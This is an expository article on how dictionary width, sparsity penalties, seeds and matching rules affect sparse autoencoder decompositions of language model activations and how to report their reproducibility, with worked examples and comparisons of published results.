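# How Dictionary Width and Sparsity Settings Change Interpretability Decompositions, and How to Report It

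## Sparse autoencoders and the settings a researcher chooses

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal workings. When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). These raw numbers mean little to a human reader. The most common tool for making sense of them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned parts. This rewriting is called a decomposition. Before training, researchers choose how many parts the SAE may learn, how many it may use at once and how to enforce that limit, and these choices can change which parts it learns.

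### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron, which is a single entry in the activation, is often a poor unit of study, although it is the natural one to start with. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

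The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property that the studied model supposedly represents, such as "this text is in French". A space of 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 directions at right angles to each other, so any further features must overlap with existing ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies this experimentally in small networks, for instance with five features in two dimensions. Overlap causes interference, which means that a readout along one feature's direction also picks up part of any overlapping feature present on the same input. If features are rare, overlapping ones seldom occur together, and a nonlinear readout can filter out most of the interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case with two features in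 one dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU (a function that turns negative numbers into zero) recovers both almost completely, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If the feature directions are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neuron axes, each neuron still responds to several features. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how much superposition and misalignment each contribute to polysemanticity in a trained model. In both cases it makes sense to look for directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons, which Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) proposes as better units of analysis.

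Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, assume that each activation is a weighted sum of unknown "ground truth" directions, with only a few nonzero coefficients on any one input. By their definition, a good decomposition contains a learned direction close to each true one. This is a strong assumption about the studied model, and it doesn't specify how many true directions there are.

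### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let $x$ be an activation with $n$ entries. An SAE with $m$ hidden units computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. $W_{enc}$ is a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $b_{enc}$ is a list of $m$ constants, and the $m$ numbers inside the brackets are the pre-activations. The function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero and leaves none negative, giving $z$, which has one value per hidden unit. The decoder multiplies $z$ by $W_{dec}$, which has $n$ rows and $m$ columns, and adds a constant offset $b_{dec}$ to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

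A latent is one hidden unit together with its column of $W_{dec}$, the direction it adds to the reconstruction. These columns form the dictionary. Details vary between papers; Cunningham and colleagues, for example, used a single matrix for the encoder and decoder.

Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make the following loss small on average over a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{aux}.$$

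The first term is the squared reconstruction error. $S(z)$ is a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, that grows when many latents are active or their values are large. $\mathcal{L}_{aux}$ is an auxiliary loss with a small weight $\alpha$. Some SAEs omit $S$ or $\mathcal{L}_{aux}$. No term measures what a latent means to a human, so any such meaning is a by-product of reconstructing well with few active latents.

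L0 and explained variance describe the outcome. L0 is the average number of latents active per input, so a higher L0 means a less sparse SAE. Explained variance is one minus the ratio of the SAE's mean squared error to the mean squared error from always guessing the average activation.

For example, suppose the activation is $x = (4, 3)$ and three latents have directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$. If the encoder rows equal these directions and all constants are zero, the pre-activations are 4, 3 and $0.8 \times 4 - 0.6 \times 3 = 1.4$.

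With a plain ReLU all three latents fire, and the reconstruction overshoots to $(5.12, 2.16)$. The 1.4 is interference, since the other two latents already account for the whole activation. Now apply TopK, a rule that keeps only the $k$ largest pre-activations:

- With $k=1$, $z = (4, 0, 0)$ and the reconstruction is $(4, 0)$, with a squared error of 9.
- With $k=2$, $z = (4, 3, 0)$ and the reconstruction is $(4, 3)$, with no error.

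These figures hold the dictionary fixed, but in practice researchers train a separate SAE for each value of $k$. Suppose that activations near $(4, 3)$ are common and that training uses $k=1$. Rotating the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ to $(0.8, 0.6)$ then lowers the loss, because that latent now has the largest pre-activation, 5, and reconstructs $(4, 3)$ alone. The SAE with $k=1$ therefore has one latent for the combination, while the SAE with $k=2$ uses a latent for each part. Both reconstruct this activation with zero error, so the error does not indicate which one matches the features of the studied model.

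### The choices before training

A setting is one combination of all the choices below except the random seed. A run is the training of one sparse autoencoder with one setting and one seed.

**Width** is the number of latents, $m$. Published values vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues tried widths from half to eight times the number of dimensions in the activation, which was 512 in the smaller of their two main models. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

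**The sparsity penalty** is the loss term or hard rule that keeps most latents at zero. Its four common forms differ in how directly they let a researcher control L0.

| Penalty | Which latents are active | What the researcher sets | Resulting L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | All with a positive pre-activation; the loss adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the latent values | $\lambda$ | Known only after training |
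| TopK | The $k$ largest on each input | $k$ | $k$ on every input |
| BatchTopK | The $B \times k$ largest across a batch of $B$ inputs | $k$ | $k$ on average, free to vary between inputs |
| JumpReLU | All above a learned threshold, one per latent; the loss adds $\lambda$ times the number of active latents | $\lambda$ | Known only after training |

Researchers use the L1 penalty instead of a count of active latents because the count's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it. Halving every latent value and doubling every decoder column halves the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction or making the latents any sparser. To prevent this, researchers fix the length of each column at one, or weight each latent value in the penalty by the length of its column. L1 also pushes the values of active latents toward zero, which makes the reconstruction less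 accurate.

JumpReLU training directly penalises L0, the number of active latents. Because this count provides no useful gradient, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) uses an artificial one that acts only on pre-activations in a narrow window around the threshold. The standard version does not target a particular L0, but the paper also describes a variant whose penalty grows as L0 moves away from a chosen value. That variant's final L0 was close to the chosen value.

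With the standard version, reaching a given L0 takes trial and error. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) aimed for JumpReLU SAEs with L0 near 16, 32 and 64. They used coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Readers therefore learn very little from a value of $\lambda$ reported without the L0 it produced.

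In BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced, an input's active latents depend on the other inputs in the batch. To remove this dependence after training, they switched to a single fixed threshold for all latents, which they estimated by averaging the smallest activation kept in each of many batches. With this threshold, some inputs to one of their SAEs activated a single latent and others activated more than 80. Because the threshold is fixed, L0 on new text can differ from $k$, so it is worth measuring. Every SAE in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK, and the overview *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the same switch to a fixed threshold.

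**The auxiliary loss** reduces the number of dead latents, which have stopped activating. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they found that up to 90% of latents were dead, and they cite an earlier SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Nominal width can therefore greatly overstate how many latents are in use. To compute the auxiliary loss, they take the part of the activation that the live latents failed to reconstruct and reconstruct it using the dead latents that respond most strongly (typically 512 of them). They add the error of this reconstruction to the training loss with a weight of about 1/32, so dead latents receive a training signal again. They also initialize the encoder and decoder with the same directions. With both measures, 7% of latents were dead in the 16-million-latent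 SAE.

**The random seed** determines the initial directions and usually the order of the training data. There is no reason to prefer one seed over another, so any part of a decomposition that changes with the seed is hard to attribute to the model being studied.

**The amount of training data** has grown along with width. Cunningham and colleagues used 5 to 50 million activations, Bussmann and colleagues a billion tokens, Rajamanoharan and colleagues 8 billion, and Gao and colleagues 40 billion for their largest SAE. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to converge grows roughly as width to the power 0.6 on GPT-2 Small and 0.65 on GPT-4, so doubling the width requires about 50% more data. If two SAEs of different widths are trained on the same number of tokens, the wider one may be further from convergence.

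### Why no held-out score settles the choice

In most of machine learning, a researcher picks settings by testing each candidate on data held back from training and keeping the best. For SAEs, the ideal test would compare the latents with the true features, but these are usually unknown in a trained language model, so researchers have to rely on indirect scores.

Reconstruction is the easiest score to compute, but it improves almost automatically with width and L0, so a researcher who chooses by it alone will pick the largest SAE with the highest L0 that the budget allows. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the unexplained share of variance in GPT-4 activations, valid while $k$ is small compared with the number of dimensions. At a width of 32,768 and $k=32$, the formula gives about 47% unexplained. Quadrupling only the width lowers this to about 42%, and quadrupling only $k$ lowers it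 to about 39%.

An SAE can have a low L0 and a low reconstruction error and still be useless as an explanation. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with $k=1$, which reconstructs perfectly because it can have a separate latent for every possible activation. They also regard comparing errors across widths as unfair, because more latents make a low error easier to reach. Even at a single width, a low error shows only that the latents reconstruct the activations well, which many different dictionaries might do.

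Researchers can also feed the reconstruction back into the studied model and measure how much worse its predictions get. This test is closer to what matters, but the result depends heavily on the measure used. The 16-million-latent SAE scores 98.2% on the standard measure, which compares the damage with that from setting the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues thought this score made the SAE look better than it was. By the measure they preferred, GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicts text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

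Interpretability scores, which measure how well a short description predicts when a latent fires, do not single out a setting either. Cunningham and colleagues found similar scores across widths, including dictionaries with fewer latents than the activation has dimensions. Gao and colleagues found that raising L0 made latents harder to explain through simple token patterns but, up to a point, made it easier to find a latent matching a known property such as sentiment. The better L0 therefore depends on the purpose. A more basic worry comes from 2026 experiments cited by Shi and colleagues, in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several such evaluations.

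In 2023, in early work applying sparse autoencoders to language models, Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity coefficient and plotted the average number of active latents (L0) against the share of variance left unexplained. If every activation consisted of a fixed number of parts, one might expect unexplained variance to fall quickly until L0 reached that number and then level off. They consistently found a smooth trade-off, with no "bump" or "knee". They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose an activation into sparse parts, but said that confirming it would take many more experiments.

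That caution seems logically sound to me, because averaging could smooth out a real knee in the curve if the true number of active features varies between inputs.

A smooth curve is therefore possible whether or not a correct decomposition exists. Someone who finds a latent for court cases in one SAE cannot tell from that run whether another width, L0 or seed would also have produced it. Any claim that rests on a decomposition raises the question of which parts of the result come from the studied model and which come from the settings.

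## How two decompositions are compared

To find out which parts of a decomposition depend on the settings, researchers train several SAEs on the same activations and look for latents that recur. Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one run need not match latent 12 in another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, illustrate this by shuffling the rows of a trained encoder and rearranging the decoder columns to fit. The shuffled SAE computes the same reconstruction from the same latents under different indices, so two runs could learn identical dictionaries and still differ at almost every index.

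Latent indices carry some information when two runs start from the same initial weights, but some of the agreement may then come from the shared start. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, that all its SAEs used the same seed. They suspect that an earlier success in matching its latents across layers depended on the shared seed.

### Three kinds of similarity

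Most comparisons use decoder directions. If two directions $d_j$ and $d_k$ have length one, their cosine similarity is the dot product $d_j \cdot d_k$. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

Some researchers take the absolute value of the cosine, which treats opposite directions as identical. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow this convention from independent component analysis, where the sign of a component is arbitrary. But SAE latents never take negative values, so latents with opposite directions push the reconstruction opposite ways. The signed cosine therefore seems safer for SAEs.

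Two latents can also be similar in when they fire or in what they do to the studied model. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define activation similarity as

$$\rho_{act}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}},$$

where $z_j$ and $z_k$ are the latents' values on the same input and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. It is 0 if the latents never fire together and 1 if their values are always proportional. For causal similarity, they remove each latent's contribution from the activation and compare the resulting changes in the model's output.

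Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0, or the reverse, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. For example, if one latent fires only on French news and another only on French poetry, but both write the same "French" direction, their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0 because they never fire together. Their causal similarity would also be 0 if the rest of the model were linear, because it would then equal activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two directions' effects on the output.

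Decoder directions remain popular partly because comparing them doesn't require running any text or images through the model. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) gives this reason and also tests the choice on CLIP, a model that links images with text. The test matched latents across three seeds, once by decoder cosine and once by each latent's average activation on 50,000 images. On each of the three consistency scores, both matchings ranked the training methods in the same order. This supports using decoder cosines to rank methods, but the two matchings could still pair many individual latents differently.

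### Turning similarities into matches

To compare dictionaries A and B, researchers first compute the cosine similarity between every latent in A and every latent in B. They summarise the resulting table in several ways.

**Mean maximum cosine similarity** is the average, across all latents in A, of each latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent in B. It doesn't require a threshold, but a moderate average could come from many moderate similarities or from a mix of near-copies and unrelated latents.

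**Many-to-one matching** counts a latent in A as matched if its highest cosine similarity with any latent in B reaches a threshold, usually 0.7. Several latents in A may match the same latent in B.

**One-to-one matching** gives each latent in A its own partner in B, choosing the pairs so that the total cosine is as large as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this best pairing efficiently. Researchers then count the pairs that reach the threshold or average the cosines of all pairs. Song and colleagues recommend the average, which they call the mean correlation coefficient:

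$$\mathrm{MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{M} \sum_{(j,k)\in M} \left|\cos(d_j^A, d_k^B)\right|.$$

Here $n$ is the smaller of the two widths and $M$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings of $n$ latents.

The following cosines show how the rules differ:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The highest values in the rows are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.90, so the mean maximum cosine similarity is 0.87. With many-to-one matching at a threshold of 0.7, all three latents in A have a match, and A1 and A2 both match B1.

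One-to-one matching can use B1 only once. The best pairing is A1 with B1, A2 with B3 and A3 with B2, which gives a total cosine of 2.50 and an average of 0.83. Two of the three pairs reach 0.7, since A2 and B3 have a cosine of 0.65. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 also reduces the many-to-one count to two, because A2's highest cosine is 0.75.

The number of matches also depends on which dictionary the matching starts from. The highest values in the columns are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.65, so many-to-one matching from B to A finds only two matches at a threshold of 0.7.

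| Rule | Matches at 0.6 | Matches at 0.7 | Matches at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-to-one, from A to B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Many-to-one, from B to A | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| One-to-one | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The two rules usually agree when the SAEs have the same width. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) applied both in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and found that the two sets of matched latents had an overlap of 0.978, measured as the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that replacing the Hungarian pairing with the highest cosine left their share of matched latents essentially unchanged. *Convergent Learning* (2015) reports a similar result for units matched between separately trained networks by correlating their activations. Both rules gave the same partner for most units, especially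 the strongly correlated ones.

Song and colleagues tested whether agreement between runs means that they have found the true directions. They used synthetic data with 16 known directions in eight dimensions, with three directions active at a time, and trained five SAEs of each type with different seeds. The MCC between runs followed the same trend as the MCC with the true directions and ended at a comparable value. For TopK SAEs, the MCC with the true directions reached 0.97. But these SAEs had the correct width and $k$, which nobody knows for a language model. With a wrong setting, runs can agree because they have learned the same wrong directions. In the earlier $(4, 3)$ example with $k=1$, the training objective favors the combined latent whatever the seed.

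### Requiring the encoder to agree

Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, which are the rows of the encoder matrix. A latent counts as shared only if both runs give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. In the example above, suppose the encoder run gives the same pairs, with encoder cosines of 0.80 for A1 and B1 and 0.60 for A3 and B2. Then only A1 is shared. Applied from A at the same threshold, the three rules find three, two and one matches, respectively.

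The cosine requirement can exclude most of the latents whose encoder and decoder pairings agree. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B trained on 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings gave the same partner for 66.61% of latents, but only 2.20% also had both cosines above 0.7. Latents can agree and still be poorly matched, because agreement shows only that the partner was the best available under both pairings.

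The 66.61% may also be higher than independent runs would produce. Ghosh and colleagues list three matched pairs from another SAE, and in two of them the latents have the same index in both runs. Each SAE has more than 16,000 latents, so this would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights. One of these same-index pairs has an average cosine below 0.2, and one of its latents responds to the word "average" while the other responds to mathematical formatting.

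Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied several measures to the same runs. For one type of SAE trained on images of handwritten digits, the mean maximum cosine similarity was 0.48. Many-to-one matching on decoder directions found partners for 48.28% of latents, but only 1.74% passed Paulo and Belrose's rule. That rule adds both one-to-one pairing and an encoder test, so we can't tell from these figures which addition caused the drop. Converting a percentage under one rule into a percentage under another requires going back to the dictionaries.

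### Reappearance probability

A comparison of two runs gives each latent a yes or a no. Gerasimov and colleagues replace this with an estimated probability. They train $N+1$ SAEs at the same setting with different seeds, choose one as the anchor, and count how many of the other $N$ contain a match for each of its latents:

$$X_i = \sum_{r=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(r)}\right) \ge \theta\right\}, \qquad \hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{N}.$$

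$d_i^{(0)}$ is the direction of latent $i$ in the anchor, $d_j^{(r)}$ is the direction of latent $j$ in run $r$, and $\theta$ is the threshold, normally 0.7. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. $\hat{p}_i$ estimates the reappearance probability, the chance that a new run at the same setting would contain a match for latent $i$.

Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. Their main experiment had 96 runs, so a stable latent needed matches in at least 91 of the other 95. With three runs, $\hat{p}_i$ can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so the labels are much less reliable. A latent with a true reappearance probability of 0.7 has a 49% chance of having a match in both other runs and being labeled stable.

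### Dictionaries of different widths

When two dictionaries differ in width, one-to-one matching always leaves some latents in the wider one without a partner. If A has 1,000 latents and B has 4,000, at least 3,000 latents in B are unmatched, however similar the dictionaries are. The matched share can therefore reach 100% of A but at most 25% of B, so researchers who report it need to say which dictionary it refers to.

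The MCC divides by the smaller width, so leftover latents don't affect it. Suppose dictionary B in the worked example gains a fourth latent, B4, whose cosines with A1, A2 and A3 are 0.20, 0.85 and 0.10. One-to-one matching now pairs A2 with B4, and the MCC rises from 0.83 to 0.90. B3 is left unmatched and no longer counts towards the score, although it is no closer to any latent in A than before.

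Many-to-one matching also tends to make A look better matched as B becomes wider, because adding latents to B can raise but never lower the highest cosine for each latent in A. Matching from B to A gives a different number. In the extended example, all three latents in A have a match at 0.7, but only three of the four in B do. Reporting both directions shows the difference.

A wider SAE may also split one latent into several, and matching each latent to a single partner handles this badly. Suppose a latent in A corresponds to four latents in B that all write its direction, each firing on a different part of its inputs. Many-to-one matching from B to A counts all four as matched, while one-to-one matching pairs only one of them with the latent in A and leaves the other three matched to different latents or unmatched.

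Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport to allow for such divisions. They weight each latent by its energy, which is its mean squared value, and rescale the weights to sum to one in each dictionary. An algorithm then distributes A's weight over B's latents, splitting one latent's weight among several partners where needed, to minimize a total penalty that is larger when weight moves between less similar latents. A small extra term keeps the solution unique. If the four latents in the example have equal energy, each receives a quarter of the original's weight. In theory, each one's activation similarity with the original is the square root of its share of the energy, here 0.5, so a threshold of 0.7 on activation similarity would have missed all four.

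Energy weighting also makes rarely or weakly active latents count for little, whereas a percentage of latents counts them all equally. The division into quarters holds in a simplified case with no other latents. In a full dictionary, the same weight is split among all latents, so the fractions are harder to interpret.

### Checking whether matches are real

A cosine threshold of 0.7 is fairly loose. Two directions with that cosine are about 46 degrees apart, and projecting one onto the other recovers only 49% of its squared length. Researchers can check the pairs that pass the threshold in several ways.

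**A curve over thresholds** shows whether a conclusion depends on the cutoff. Gerasimov and colleagues recomputed their stable and unstable shares over a range of thresholds. The stable share necessarily fell for every type of SAE as the threshold rose, but the order of the types stayed the same, so the comparison between types depends less on the cutoff than any single percentage does. They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of thresholds, the stable share remained large for the trained model but collapsed for the random one. The same SAE training recipe is evidently not enough to produce the matches.

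**A randomly rotated dictionary** shows how many matches arise by chance, because rotation preserves all angles within the dictionary but destroys any correspondence with the other one. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, rotated one of each pair of dictionaries and found that no pair of latents reached a cosine of 0.7. This is a weak test on its own, because among 8,192 random directions in 512 dimensions, the sizes they used on their smallest model, the highest cosine with a given direction is usually below 0.2. Rotation also removes any tendency of both dictionaries to favour the same broad region of activation space, and that tendency could raise cosines even if no latent recurs.

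Lim and colleagues made better use of the rotation when they tested their main finding, that latents with many close neighbours in their own dictionary were more likely to be stable. Crowding and stability are both computed from decoder cosines, so the link could have been a by-product of how densely the directions are packed. To check this, they created false labels by marking as stable the latents with the highest cosines to the rotated dictionary, in the same proportion as the real labels. Crowding predicted the false labels no better than chance, with an AUROC (the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) of about 0.50, compared with 0.82 for the real labels.

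They also tried setting the threshold from the data. For each value of $k$, they measured the highest cosine between a latent and several randomly chosen others, and used the 95th percentile as the threshold. At $k=256$, this raised the share of latents with a match from at most 4.4% under the fixed threshold to between 12.6% and 15%. That was still far below the shares at smaller $k$, so a badly chosen threshold explained only part of the difference.

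**Correlating activations** tests whether latents with similar directions also fire on the same tokens. Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between each latent they had labelled stable and its best match in another run, at both $k=64$ and $k=128$. The median was at most 0.03 for each of three controls: the second-best match, the nearest neighbour in the same dictionary, and a random latent that fires about equally often. The correlation was highest (0.95) among the most crowded tenth of latents, where matching a latent to the wrong neighbour would have been easiest.

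This is good evidence that most of their matches are genuine. But they checked only latents that had already passed the cosine test, so they couldn't have found latents that fire alike but write different directions. The result also doesn't show that matched latents have the same effect on the model, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have a high decoder cosine and how many pass a test of their effects on the model's output. In DINOv2, an image model, a larger share of pairs passed the output test at layer 11 than at layer 6.

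**Comparing whole subspaces** can reveal agreement that no comparison of single latents would find. Take one run with three latents along the axes of a three-dimensional space and another with latents along

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2).$$

The highest cosine similarity between latents from the two runs is 0.67, so none match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets of latents span exactly the same space.

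Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern among their unstable latents. They took the decoder directions of the unstable latents in one run and computed the $r$-dimensional subspace that captures most of their variance. They then measured how much variance this subspace captures among the unstable latents of another run. It captured nearly as much as a subspace computed from the second run's own latents. The unstable latents therefore occupy much the same subspace in both runs, even though few of them recur individually.

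Agreement at small $r$ is stronger evidence than agreement at large $r$, because a random subspace with $r$ of $d$ dimensions captures a fraction $r/d$ of the variance on average. The unstable latents were spread over much of the space, with an effective dimension 59% to 65% that of the full space, compared with about 80% for stable latents.

### Why published percentages are not comparable

Paulo and Belrose report that two SAEs trained on layer 6 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, share 42% of their latents. Lim and colleagues report that 67% of latents are stable at layer 6 of a version of the same model. The two figures use different definitions, and the studies also differ in SAE width, amount of training data and the exact activations studied, so the higher figure does not show that the SAEs of Lim and colleagues are more reproducible.

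| Work | Matching rule | Threshold | Runs | Latents counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | One-to-one, encoder and decoder must agree | 0.7 for both | 2 or 9 | All |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Many-to-one, decoder | 0.7 | 96 in the main experiment | All |
| Lim and colleagues | Many-to-one, decoder | 0.7, or set from the data | 3, with one check using 5 | All, or only those that fire often enough |
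| Jedryszek and Crook | Both of the above, with absolute decoder cosines | 0.7 | 3 | All, or only "alive" latents |
| Song and colleagues | One-to-one, average absolute decoder cosine | None | 5 on synthetic data | All |

Adding runs can make a decomposition look more or less stable, depending on how matches are counted. Lim and colleagues require a match in every other run, so extra runs can only lower the stable share. Paulo and Belrose also count latents that have no match in any other run, and extra runs give each latent more chances to match. The share of latents found in only one SAE was 58% with two runs and about 35% with nine. Given eight other runs, a latent with a reappearance probability of 0.7 has a 6% chance of matching in all of them and a more than 99.9% chance of matching in at least one.

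Counting dead latents can change the result severalfold. At $k=256$, Lim and colleagues found 3.4% of all latents stable, but about 16% of those that fired at least 100 times on 1.31 million test tokens. For one digit-image SAE, Jedryszek and Crook report that 12.54% of all latents are shared, compared with 22.50% of alive latents. They count a latent as alive if the cosine between its own encoder and decoder directions is above 0.1, regardless of how often it fires.

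Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues trained every run on the same data in the same order, so their figures measure the effect of the initial weights alone. Lim and colleagues think the shared order probably made their runs easier to match, and they did not test whether their stable latents would still appear if the data were reshuffled.

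## What dictionary width changes

Experiments show that widening an SAE changes its existing latents as well as adding new ones, so choosing a width is harder than widening the dictionary until the feature of interest appears. An SAE with too few latents merges correlated features. As the dictionary widens, broad latents split into narrower ones, stop firing on some of their inputs, or are replaced by latents for combinations of features.

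### Too few latents: feature hedging

Suppose a model represents two features and its SAE has only one latent. Ideally the latent would capture one feature and ignore the other. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that if the features are correlated, the latent also captures part of the other. They call this feature hedging and attribute it to the reconstruction term of the loss.

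A short calculation shows why. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be directions of length one at right angles to each other. The latent fires with value 1 exactly when $f_1$ is present, and $f_2$ accompanies $f_1$ with probability $q$. Let the decoder direction be $f_1 + s f_2$, where $s$ is the share of $f_2$ mixed in. The squared error is $s^2$ if $f_2$ is absent and $(1-s)^2$ if it is present, so the expected error per firing is

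$$E(s) = (1-q)\,s^2 + q\,(1-s)^2 = s^2 - 2qs + q.$$

This error is lowest at $s = q$, where it equals $q(1-q)$. The best decoder direction is therefore the blurred direction $f_1 + q f_2$, while the pure direction $f_1$ has an error of $q$. For $q = 0.3$, mixing in $f_2$ lowers the error from 0.30 to 0.21. More training data would not help, because the blurred direction minimizes the error. Matching would not reveal the problem, because the blurred direction has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with $f_1$.

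At $q = 1$ the error of the mixed latent is zero, so adding a second latent cannot reduce it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes more generally that if two features always occur together, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them at any width without further assumptions.

The decoder's constant offset changes the result slightly. On inputs without $f_1$, the latent is inactive, so only the offset can reconstruct $f_2$. If $f_2$ occurs on those inputs with probability $r$, the best offset contains $r f_2$, and the latent's share of $f_2$ becomes $q - r$. Hedging therefore depends on how much more often $f_2$ occurs with $f_1$ than without it.

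The one-latent experiments in Chanin et al. fit this formula. Chanin and colleagues placed two features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space and varied how often the second occurred with the first.

| Relation between the features | $q$ | $r$ | Predicted share, $q - r$ | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Only $f_1$; the offset contained 0.2 of $f_2$ |
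| $f_2$ occurs only with $f_1$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | $f_1$ plus about a quarter as much $f_2$ |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Some $f_2$ with a weak L1 penalty, none with a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | $f_1$ minus some $f_2$ |

The share in the second row is a little above 0.2. The calculation held the latent's value at 1, but a trained encoder also picks up part of $f_2$, so the value rises when $f_2$ is present. If the encoder and decoder use the same direction, the best share is 0.24.

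A stronger L1 penalty removed hedging only when the features were positively correlated. In that case, a latent that includes some $f_2$ also fires when $f_2$ occurs alone, and the penalty discourages those extra firings. In the other two correlated cases, mixing the features adds no firings for the penalty to discourage. Adding a second latent worked better, letting the SAE recover both features exactly whether their correlation was positive or negative. When $f_2$ occurs only with $f_1$, a second latent creates a different problem, described below.

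### Hedging in language models

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging indirectly. If an old latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, adding a latent for that feature should remove that part from the old one. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents and trained it on another 250 million. For comparison, they also trained the original SAE on the same extra tokens without adding latents. They then took the difference between the two versions of each old decoder direction and measured how much of it lay in the space spanned by the new latents. They subtracted the amount that lay in the space spanned by 64 random directions. The "hedging degree" is the average of this result over all old latents.

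They measured it in Gemma 2 2B at widths from 128 to 65,536. It fell as width grew but never reached zero, and it was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below. Very low L0 also raised it in BatchTopK SAEs, though far less than narrow width did.

In one case, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents came to fire on references to CSS stylesheets in HTML. The existing latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly when linking stylesheets. Before the addition, the "rel" latent evidently carried part of the stylesheet direction.

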